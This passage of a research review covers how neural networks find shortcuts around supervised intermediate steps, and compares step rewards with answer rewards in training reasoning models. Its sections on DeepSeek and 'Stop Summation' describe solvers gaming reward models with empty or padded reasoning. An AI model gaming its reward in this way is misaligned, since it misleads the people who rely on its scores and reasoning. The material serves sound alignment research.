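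The network first memorised its training pairs, and became accurate on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. With enough training data, this delay disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift away from memorising to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so the penalty slowly favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, training on the answers never made the network generalise. Weight decay favours small weights rather than quick computation, so it is not guaranteed to favour the faster of two methods.

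More than one general method can also produce the same answers. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that Transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, both of which place the numbers on circles. The "Clock" algorithm resembles the way people read a clock, while the "Pizza" algorithm is unfamiliar but interpretable.

### Labelled states, reached by another route

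*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that, unlike modular addition, have a long chain of steps a network could skip. In each task, a simple machine reads a sequence of symbols and updates its state after every symbol. In one, a robot moves left or right along a corridor of nine cells and stays put when a wall blocks it. In another, the network must give the order of five objects after a series of rearrangements.

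The training data gave the correct state after each of 100 symbols, so it labeled every step of the obvious method, which is to update the state one symbol at a time. But the networks had at most 16 layers, too few to reach the end of the sequence at one update per layer. The best of 20 runs still reached more than 99% accuracy on all 19 tasks. Two layers were enough for the corridor task, while the five-object task took 13.

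Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the sequence length. They proved that a shortcut always exists whose number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the length, and that some tasks need even fewer. For the corridor, a network can add up all the moves, find the last time the robot was at a wall, and count from there, since earlier moves no longer matter. In a trained four-layer network, the pattern of attention (the mechanism that gathers information from earlier positions) was consistent with this method. Attention in the first layer was spread evenly over all previous moves, and parts of the last layer concentrated attention on recent visits to a wall. This suggests that the network used the shortcut, but they did not intervene on the activations to confirm it.

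Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did intervene on the models' activations. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, again with a label for the state after every rearrangement. They then changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model on the result, and restored the original activations for the first few positions at a single layer. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held information required for the answer at that layer.

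In a model that updated the state step by step, information about the first move would advance by one position per layer. Instead, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer. This fits what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines moves in blocks of doubling size. For eight moves a₁ to a₈, written in the order they happen, it works like this:

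$$\big((a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)\big)\,\big((a_5a_6)(a_7a_8)\big).$$

One layer combines the moves into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and a third combines the fours into eight. A hundred moves take seven rounds instead of 99. The calculation for eight moves passes through the states after two and four moves, which were labelled in the training data. It doesn't use the states after three, five, six and seven moves, although the model must also output those at their own positions. It also uses the combined effect of moves five to eight, which is not a state and appears in no label.

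So a label on an intermediate state makes the network produce that state somewhere, but does not make it use that state to compute the next one. The labels may still help the network learn its shortcut. When Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the states in the five-object task, their Transformers became less accurate. Weaker labels were enough on other tasks, such as the corridor, where a network trained only on labels for whether the robot was at a wall reached 100% accuracy.

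### Steering the choice of method

Some of Li and colleagues' models learned a variant called the parity-associative algorithm. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise, and the parity of a sequence of rearrangements depends only on how many of them are odd. An early layer can compute this parity for all positions at once. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three, and the model then finds the right one by combining blocks as before.

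Patching also supports this account. Restoring the original activations at some positions in these models' middle layers produced answers that were partly right but had the wrong parity, as expected if the model had already computed parity elsewhere. Li and colleagues caution that several mechanisms could produce the same patterns, but they found no evidence of step-by-step updating in any model.

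Which algorithm a model learned could depend on something as incidental as the order of its training data. Extra training tasks, however, steered the choice:

| Extra training | Algorithm learned on three objects |
|---|---|
| None, GPT-2 | Either, about equally often |
| None, Pythia from random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| None, Pythia already trained on text | Mostly associative |
| Predict the parity of each state first | Parity-associative |
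| Make parity readable from an early layer | Parity-associative |
| Predict the next symbol in patterned documents first | Associative |
| Short sequences before long ones, GPT-2 | Either (associative in two of five runs) |

Making parity readable from an early layer is intermediate supervision of the activations. Parity is a correct and useful partial result, but supervising it led models to the parity-associative algorithm, which is usually worse than the associative one. Associative models generally learned faster and stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the exact state right. When the readout had to recover the current move as well as the parity, models typically generalised better, perhaps because this kept the early layer from discarding information that later layers needed.

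This is some of the clearest evidence that supervising an intermediate result can keep a learner from a better method. The models lost reliability rather than speed, since both algorithms combine moves in blocks that double in size. The harm came from the choice of target. The patterned documents, whose vocabulary was the six rearrangements, also changed which algorithm the models learned, but for the better and without labelling any step of the task. Random documents with the same vocabulary had no effect.

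### One running sum, two circuits

Bai and colleagues trained small networks on four-digit multiplication. The networks failed without an extra training target for each digit's running sum, and succeeded with it. Another network of the same size got every test product right after training that began with written working and gradually removed it. Examining the networks' internal computations partly explains these results.

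Some digits of a product depend on more single-digit products than others. The last digit of 1234 × 5678 needs only 4 × 8, while the third from the right needs six such products and the fourth needs ten. Trained on answers alone, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, later learned the third from the right, and then stopped improving, even though its remaining errors still produced gradients. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. When they changed one input digit at a time, they found that the network's predictions for the middle digits did not respond to all the input digits that determine the correct values.

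The network that had seen written working computes the third digit from the right roughly as follows. It needs the products whose places add up to hundreds, plus whatever the tens column carries over:

$$2\times 8 + 3\times 7 + 4\times 6 + 5 = 66,$$

which gives the digit 6 and carries 6. Its first layer gathers pairs of digits, such as the 2 and the 8, and leaves information about their product at positions earlier in the text. When the time comes to write the digit, the second layer collects what it needs from those positions. A probe can also recover the running sum, 66 in this case, much more accurately than from the failed network.

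The network learned from written steps that went row by row, first 1234 × 8, then 1234 × 70, with a running total of the rows and no column sums. The finished network instead gathers products by column, which suits a model that has to write the answer one digit at a time. Gradually deleting the steps evidently left it free to rearrange the calculation.

The network trained with the running sum as an extra target has a similar circuit. Like the other network, it collects pairs in the first layer, but it has an additional component in the second layer that attends to all the relevant digits at once. Both networks represent the running sum, but they seem to compute it through somewhat different connections. The comparison is based on attention maps, without patching to confirm it, so the details are less certain than for modular addition.

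The written working also did not specify how the network should represent a digit. In the network that learned from it, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon, the odd digits on the other, and each digit directly across from the one that differs from it by five. Six simple waves reproduce almost all of this pattern, much as a few frequencies did for modular addition. In the failed network, the digits form no obvious pattern.

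### Present but unused

A network can also hold the textbook intermediate results without using them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer Transformers to pick out one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For N = 472, B = 10 and D = 1, a person following the formula would divide 472 by 10, round 47.2 down to 47, and take the last digit, 7. The networks learned from answers only and got 99.83% of new problems right. Probes at the position where the network reads D recovered the power Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. Taken alone, these results suggest that the network follows the formula.

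Patching gave a different result. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with the equivalent from another problem. Suppose the other problem has N = 815 and is otherwise the same. If the output were reading the quotient, it would now receive 81.5 and answer 1, but in tests of this kind the answer never changed. Changing only the base made no difference either. But when the other problem asked for a different digit, say D = 2, the network gave that problem's answer, here 4, more than 99% of the time. The output positions therefore read the position of the requested digit from there and do not use the quotient that is also present.

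A search for a small set of connections that could carry out most of the computation found largely separate routes for N, B and D, which meet only at the output. These routes used about a fifth of the possible connections and, on their own, gave the right answer 93.4% of the time. Other sets of connections might perform equally well, so this result does not rule out every staged calculation.

Another weakness of the probes was that they could read the quotient substantially from the random network even before training, and in some places nearly as well as afterwards. This matters for any training method that requires only that a step be recoverable from the activations. Such a penalty for the quotient would have had little to correct in these networks, and they could have satisfied it without changing how they reach the answer. In the multiplication network, the same kind of penalty worked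 on a quantity that the network needed but lacked.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, inspected a model that had learned from written steps but reasons in latent vectors. Its training method, CODI, teaches one network both to write out the steps before answering and to answer after passing through six latent vectors instead. Training pulls the activations in the latent mode towards those in the written mode only at the point just before the answer.

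In this task, each new state is the old state times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. From the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the states are 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. On problems of this length, the latent vectors hold the 22, and the model uses it. When Liang and Pan altered the middle input and then restored the original activations at the marker just before the latent vectors, accuracy returned to 100%. Restoring the first latent vector recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later ones recovered nothing, although a probe could still read the state from all six. The last input affected the answer directly, through a separate path.

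On problems with four or more updates, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. Liang and Pan attribute this to the task, which often erases information about earlier states. If the next input is 10, the states 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so later states don't depend on which one came before. A model can therefore often skip the early steps, much as the robot's early moves stop mattering once it reaches a wall. With a prime modulus, every input except zero keeps all the states distinct. Accuracy then fell, and the intermediate states became hard to find or vanished. Missing steps can therefore mean either that the model did not need them or that it could not compute them, and accuracy helps to tell which.

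### Efficient and brittle shortcuts

A shortcut can be a better method or a fragile one, depending partly on where the learner has to use it. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers to track the parity of 40-bit strings in which half the bits were ones on average. Accuracy was high on similar strings but dropped when the share of ones changed, and it was worst for numbers of ones that had been rare in training. This is probably because the networks count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd or even.

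Counting the ones is a valid way to compute parity for strings of any length, and a single layer can do it for all positions at once. The weak part is looking up whether the count is odd or even, because the network has to learn separately that 31 is odd and 32 is even, and fewer than one in a thousand training strings contain more than 30 ones. Updating the parity one bit at a time involves only two states, and both appear constantly in training.

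More generally, a shortcut can replace a few familiar states with a new quantity that takes many values, and its reliability then depends on how well the training data covers those values. The circular method for modular addition avoids this problem because training includes all 113 numbers. The associative algorithm falls in between, since models that learned it were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. An overseer in amplification who keeps moving to larger problems would run into such limits, though training at each new size would also extend the coverage.

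Writing out steps doesn't automatically remove the shortcut. Liu and colleagues had their networks write down the state after each symbol and read it back before the next, which ought to make updating one step at a time easy. This did not improve accuracy on longer sequences, because the network could still use the shortcut instead of the written states. Liu and colleagues then added a bias towards nearby positions, which made it hard for the network to use distant symbols. With both changes, the networks stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings and on every tested mix of zeros and ones. They were slower than the shortcut, though, because they needed one step per symbol.

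A network can get every labelled step right and still have learned a bad rule. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* trained several small networks on single steps of binary long multiplication. The input is a grid that already contains the product of every pair of bits. At each step, values move diagonally towards one column, and carries pass along that column. Each training example started from a random point in the calculation, and its label was the correct grid one step later.

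All the networks learned to predict that next grid perfectly. But when they applied their own rule repeatedly on larger grids, a Transformer with 6,625 parameters failed completely, as did four other designs. A network with 321 parameters, which used only neighbouring cells as input and rounded every value to a whole number, multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits without an error in testing. It had trained on numbers of two to six bits. One proposed reason for the Transformer's failure is that its attention weights depend on the size of the grid, so a rule that was exact on small grids became noisy on large ones. The small network is reliable but slow, since it needs about as many rounds as the numbers have bits, or 4,106 rounds for the longest numbers.

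## Rewarding steps or answers in large-scale language-model training

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning and writes its own reasoning, supervising the steps means judging them. Opinion on whether this is worthwhile has shifted quickly. In 2023, step rewards looked clearly better than answer rewards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model that it had trained without step rewards, but by November it was training another model on judgements of that model's reasoning.

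### Two scores for one solution

A reward model is a network that scores another model's output. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two kinds at DeepMind. One of their examples separates the two well. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's solution had two steps:

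1. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every two days.

The answer is right, and so is the arithmetic, but the reason given in the second step is nonsense.

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right. A process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are right. For this solution, they would train on different labels:

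| Point in the solution | Label for the outcome model | Label for the process model |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | Correct | Correct |
| After step 2 | Correct | Incorrect |

In this setup both models give a score after every step, and only the labels differ. A program can produce the outcome labels by comparing answers, while the process labels require someone to read the solution.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

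Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among solutions with a right answer, the share in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training of the solver | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
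|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
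| Imitation, then rewards from the process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as imitating full solutions, with labels of one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But far more of those right answers came from wrong reasoning. In the last two rows, where a reward model also trained the solver, step labels had no advantage on either measure. The figures for wrong reasoning are rough because annotators checked only 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The 3.4% would be 0% if an error counted only when both annotators found one, and 6.8% if one annotator was enough.

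One reason for the tie is that the outcome model had partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps in other domains can more easily lead to results that people rate highly.

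The solver trained by expert iteration, as AlphaZero does. When using the process model, it proposed 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the model scored highest, and continued from there. As in MONA, a step received no reward for what happened later.

### A clear win at selecting solutions

The strongest early evidence for step labels came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used models based on GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. Human labellers marked each step of a solution, up to the first mistake, as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current process model, because each contained at least one mistake that the model had missed.

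They then tested how well a reward model could pick a correct solution. For each of 500 held-out problems, a fixed solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The process model scored a solution by multiplying its scores for the steps. If it gave the two face-mask steps 0.98 and 0.10, the solution would score about 0.1. The process model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It beat the outcome model at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the number increased. On about 230 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

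The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the labels might not explain the whole difference in performance. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model replaced the human labellers. They trained several small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels still gave clearly the best results. Whole-solution labels from the large process model came second, ahead of labels from checking the final answer, which count solutions like the face-mask one as correct.

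This is good evidence that step labels produce better judges, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solver. Selecting among finished solutions is an easier use of a judge because the solver's weights never change, so the solver cannot learn to write steps that exploit the judge's mistakes. It also cannot learn a new method, so the test doesn't show whether training with the judge would make that harder.

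### DeepSeek's return to answer rewards

DeepSeek trained its solver on a much larger scale and rewarded it mainly for answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and training compared their rewards:

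$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 attempts are right and the format rewards are equal, each right attempt gets an advantage A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training would reinforce the nonsensical face-mask step along with the rest of that solution.

Despite this crude credit assignment, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although it was not directly rewarded for doing either. It scored 95.9% on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used. A stronger base model probably accounts for much of that improvement, but it occurred without step rewards.

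DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps (process reward models) or final answers. It had found that solvers learned to exploit these models during large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the reasoning behind published research, DeepSeek dropped them also because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

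DeepSeek also made this choice because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the solver's exploration. This hypothesis is much like the original argument for discarding the decomposition. DeepSeek points out that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that R1-Zero learned to do.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Rewarding reasoning for its readability may also make it a less reliable guide to the computation that produces the answer.

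Scores on two mathematics competitions suggest what readability cost:

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, answer and format rewards only | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| New start, trained on readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% |

These figures are weak evidence that human-style reasoning holds a solver back. Both competitions have few problems, the stages differ in several ways, and DeepSeek attributes the drop in the second row to the small number of examples. The final model also caught up on one test. The examples gave the solver reasoning to imitate, so the figures don't show what effect a judge of the solver's own steps would have had.

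### How solvers exploit step rewards

Other researchers have documented the gaming that worried DeepSeek. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes three ways solvers got high step rewards without solving problems. Some wrote preliminary thoughts and never reached the solution. Others put everything into a single step, because the training method penalised responses with more steps. Others wrote no real steps, only meaningless openings. The process model gave these openings high scores because it scored text from left to right and could not take into account that nothing useful would follow.

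The researchers propose valuing a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum, so that extra steps cannot make up for a bad one, and adding a reward for the correct answer. Even with both changes, training collapsed at step 365 when they doubled the weight of the step rewards for a seven-billion-parameter model.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) likewise rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to gaming and finds that step rewards encourage wordy but empty reasoning. Outcome rewards have this advantage only when there are correct answers to check against. A solver can also game a learned judge of outcomes, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek used rewards from that model only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the solver to exploit it.

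Process models have also become less useful for selecting solutions. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that they gave little or no benefit with strong solvers such as DeepSeek-R1 and were sometimes worse than majority voting. Having R1 judge its own solutions instead could also be unreliable. On one olympiad problem, it approved 39 of its 64 solutions, but only ten of those 39 were correct.

In programming, a step can look sensible but contribute nothing. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) applied step rewards to models that repair software over many actions. The average reward barely distinguished success from failure: it was 0.489 on tasks the models solved and 0.482 on tasks they didn't. The rewards favoured efficient-looking sequences of actions, some of which left the repair incomplete.

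### Judging whole proofs

Answer rewards don't work for mathematical proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument for it needs to be judged. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore returned to judging the reasoning. It trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and used a second check, called meta-verification, to catch cases where the verifier reported a fault that didn't exist. DeepSeek then rewarded the solver for the quality of its proofs and for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

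As the solver improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so DeepSeek spent more computation on verification. It then used the verifier's slower, more careful judgements as labels to train the next verifier, without human annotation. This closely resembles amplification followed by distillation. The resulting system performed strongly on competition mathematics. Because the verifier assesses a finished argument, the solver can choose its own approach, provided that the verifier can follow it.

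Automated checking is also becoming a source of step labels for proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge ordinary written proofs, using step labels grounded in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each inference. At test time the model receives only the written proof. Using Lean replaces much of the expert labour behind a dataset like PRM800K, and the labels are better grounded than labels from another model.

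### Checking steps without a learned judge

A program can also check steps directly during training, which removes the learned judge that solvers exploit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this on GSM8K with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They combined it with the usual outcome reward, using a weight λ:

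$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

| Weight on steps (λ) | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps gave ten points more than rewarding only the answer. That is a large gain for a small model, though each figure comes from a single training run. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so rewarding the steps also partly rewards the answer.

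Rewarding steps did not improve the steps themselves. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model with step rewards were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the model with answer rewards. The step-reward model's solutions also differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6. A step could earn credit for containing an expected number even if the solution around it repeated or contradicted itself. With λ = 0.9, which includes a small reward for the answer, the share of sound solutions rose to 60%. The answer reward seems to have made the reasoning more coherent, but the sample is too small to support further conclusions.

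Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked a wider range of claims, using chess as the main test. The model first trained on 10,000 artificial analyses with a fixed layout. Each one considers three candidate moves and states what each captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program can find these claims by their position in the text and compare them with the rules of chess or with Stockfish, a strong chess program. The reward combines the format, the chosen move and the individual claims:

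$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Here r_k is the score for one type of claim. The weights w_k change during training so that the claims the model gets wrong most often count for more.

| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in win rates (0 to 1) | Move agreed with the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, artificial analyses only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
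| Then move rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B, artificial analyses only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Then move rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Then move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

With rewards for the move alone, the Llama model often gave one candidate the highest chance of winning and then played another. Rewarding the claims fixed this, but it hardly changed how often either model found the best move. The result on GSM8K was similar. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got 76.0% of answers right with answer rewards and 76.3% with step rewards added, while the share of correct calculations in its reasoning rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. (A check on calculations alone would still pass the second face-mask step, because 6 × 2 is 12.)

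This casts some doubt on the ten-point gain that Palandye and colleagues found with a similarly sized model on the same kind of problem. Their model reached only 53.8% with answer rewards, so the step rewards may have made up for a weak baseline. When answer rewards already work well, rewarding the steps seems mainly to improve the written reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model on move rewards alone, without the fixed layout, under different limits on output length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it often listed legal moves at length. With a limit of 1,024, it learned to answer in about 200 tokens and was about as accurate, while with 512 it failed to learn. Answer rewards thus left the model free to find a much shorter way of answering under a tighter limit. But some of what it learned was shallow, such as relying on the checkmate symbol in the notation instead of analysing the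 position.

### Step checking that emerges from answer rewards

The outcome model of Uesato and colleagues gained some ability to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a training method. The judge reasons in writing, then labels each step and predicts the outcome, but only the prediction earns a reward. In one example, a solution evaluates zero raised to a huge power as 1, because any positive number raised to the power zero is 1. If the judge's written reasoning identifies this mix-up, the judge is more likely to reject the answer, so training reinforces that kind of checking.

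The researchers tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The scores combine both abilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Human step labels from PRM800K | 56.5 |
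| Qwen2.5 72B | Automatic step labels | 78.3 |

The comparison with PRM800K favours the newer model, but the 25-point gain over the same model before training is strong evidence that step labels are not always necessary. The written reasoning was essential, since outcome training raised a related model's step score by 13.9 points when the judge reasoned first and by 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

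The effect is less dependable elsewhere. Another model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned to recognise bad solutions without locating the error. Gains were also smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, since such tasks can fail because of something the model didn't do. Better step labels didn't help much with selection either. When choosing among eight solutions, the judge picked a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

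### Revealing part of a worked solution

A solver learns nothing from answer rewards if it never reaches a right answer. If it gets each of 16 steps right half the time, only one attempt in 65,536 will succeed. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) introduce AdaBack in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, using the steps of a worked solution as a starting point instead of a target. AdaBack shows the solver the beginning of the solution, lets it write the rest, and rewards only correctness.

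How much of a solution the solver sees depends on how well it is doing on that problem. For example, if it sees 60% of a solution and enough of its attempts succeed, next time it sees a random share between nothing and 60%. If too few succeed, it sees more than 60%. In the ideal case, the solver first learns the last step, then the last two, and eventually the whole solution, through a series of short searches instead of one long search that would almost never succeed.

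A variant of the parity task shows how much this can help. The solver reads 16 bits X₁ to X₁₆ and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair, Yᵢ, can be anything, and the second must satisfy

$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i, \qquad Z_0 = 0,$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. If X starts 1, 0 and the solver chooses Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ = 1, then Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 0.

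The solver has to discover which three earlier bits determine each Z. Learning this by imitating complete solutions takes too many examples, and random attempts at the whole sequence almost never earn the full reward. But when AdaBack reveals everything except the last pair, about half of all guesses are right. The solver can also try both values of Y₁₆ on the same input and find that changing it changes the correct Z₁₆. This identifies one of the three bits, which makes the other two much easier to find.

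With 1,024 examples, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 training iterations. With imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the format. It had not fully learned the task after 16,000 iterations with R3, an earlier method that also reveals partial solutions but doesn't adjust the amount to the model's progress.

The gains on word problems were smaller. Amani and colleagues used GSM8K and a version that joins two problems into one:

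| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Joined problems, 1B | Joined problems, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | 7.9% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 36.7% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 8.5% | 49.2% |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 11.3% | 42.2% |

For the larger model, imitating full solutions before AdaBack lowered accuracy on the joined problems from 49.2% to 42.2%. Amani and colleagues suggest that imitation can narrow the solver's search too early. This would support the case against making a learner copy the overseer's steps, but imitation raised the smaller model's accuracy. AdaBack gave no benefit to models that could already solve most of the training problems, so its main use is to get learning started.

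AdaBack constrains the solver less than imitation does, because it rewards any ending that reaches the right answer. But the beginnings still come from one worked solution, so until the solver can solve problems without them, it mainly practises continuing someone else's approach.

### Correct but unfamiliar steps

Whether a step judge penalises correct but unfamiliar steps depends partly on the labels it is trained on. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark the first step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This rule does not count an unusual but sound step as a mistake. But the annotators could see the reference solution, which may have made them more suspicious of other approaches.

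Lightman and colleagues' instructions were less permissive. Labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, and the researchers decided afterwards whether neutral steps counted as good or bad. A clever step whose purpose isn't yet clear could easily be labelled neutral, and whether the judge penalised it would then depend on the researchers' decision.

Automatic labels have a different bias. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that *LeanPRM* describes, has a model continue from a step many times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The score depends on what the model can finish, not on whether the step looks familiar to a person. A good first step scores badly if the model can't complete the solution from it, and a false step can score well if later mistakes cancel it out.

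Matching steps against a reference solution penalises other routes by design. In the earlier problem, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 4 pens and shares the rest among 8 classes. The reference steps give 60, 56 and 7. A solver could instead divide all 60 pens by 8 to get 7.5, divide the 4 pens the school keeps by 8 to get 0.5, and subtract to get 7. At most two of its four results (60, 7.5, 0.5 and 7) match the reference, so the process reward of Palandye and colleagues would be at most 0.5. A solver that followed the reference would get 1, although an answer reward would score both solvers the same.

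A judge can also mark a correct step as wrong because of an earlier mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that an error may look plausible at first and show only in its consequences. If the solver leaves out the 4 pens, it may write, plausibly, that the classes share 60. The judge might not flag a problem until 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, because nobody can hand out half a pen, but that division is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore also check whether each step supports the next, and work backwards from the visible failure to its likely source.

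None of these studies measured how often a judge rejects steps that are correct but unfamiliar. ProcessBench comes closest, since it includes solutions with no mistakes and penalizes a judge for objecting to them. But its scores don't separate unusual methods from routine ones. A direct test would give a judge two correct solutions to each problem, one by a common method and one by a rare method, and compare the scores. A second test would train two copies of a solver, one with step rewards and one with answer rewards, and count how many of the rare methods each still used afterwards.

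## Training language models that split tasks into subtasks

The solvers in the previous experiments write all their reasoning in one response. Some newer systems let a language model hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself and combine their results. These systems are the current language models closest to amplification, because the same model answers both the whole task and its parts. Each part also has its own result, which training can reward separately.

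### A fixed tree of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, which OpenAI built to summarise novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model, GPT-3, could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually continued for two more levels until a single summary covered the whole book. The program fixed this tree of summaries in advance, so the model did none of the splitting itself.

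People supervised individual nodes of the tree, either by writing a summary for the model to imitate or by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. Their choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning, and no reward passed from one node to another. Supervising single nodes saved labellers time, because reading and summarising a whole book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as handling one node.

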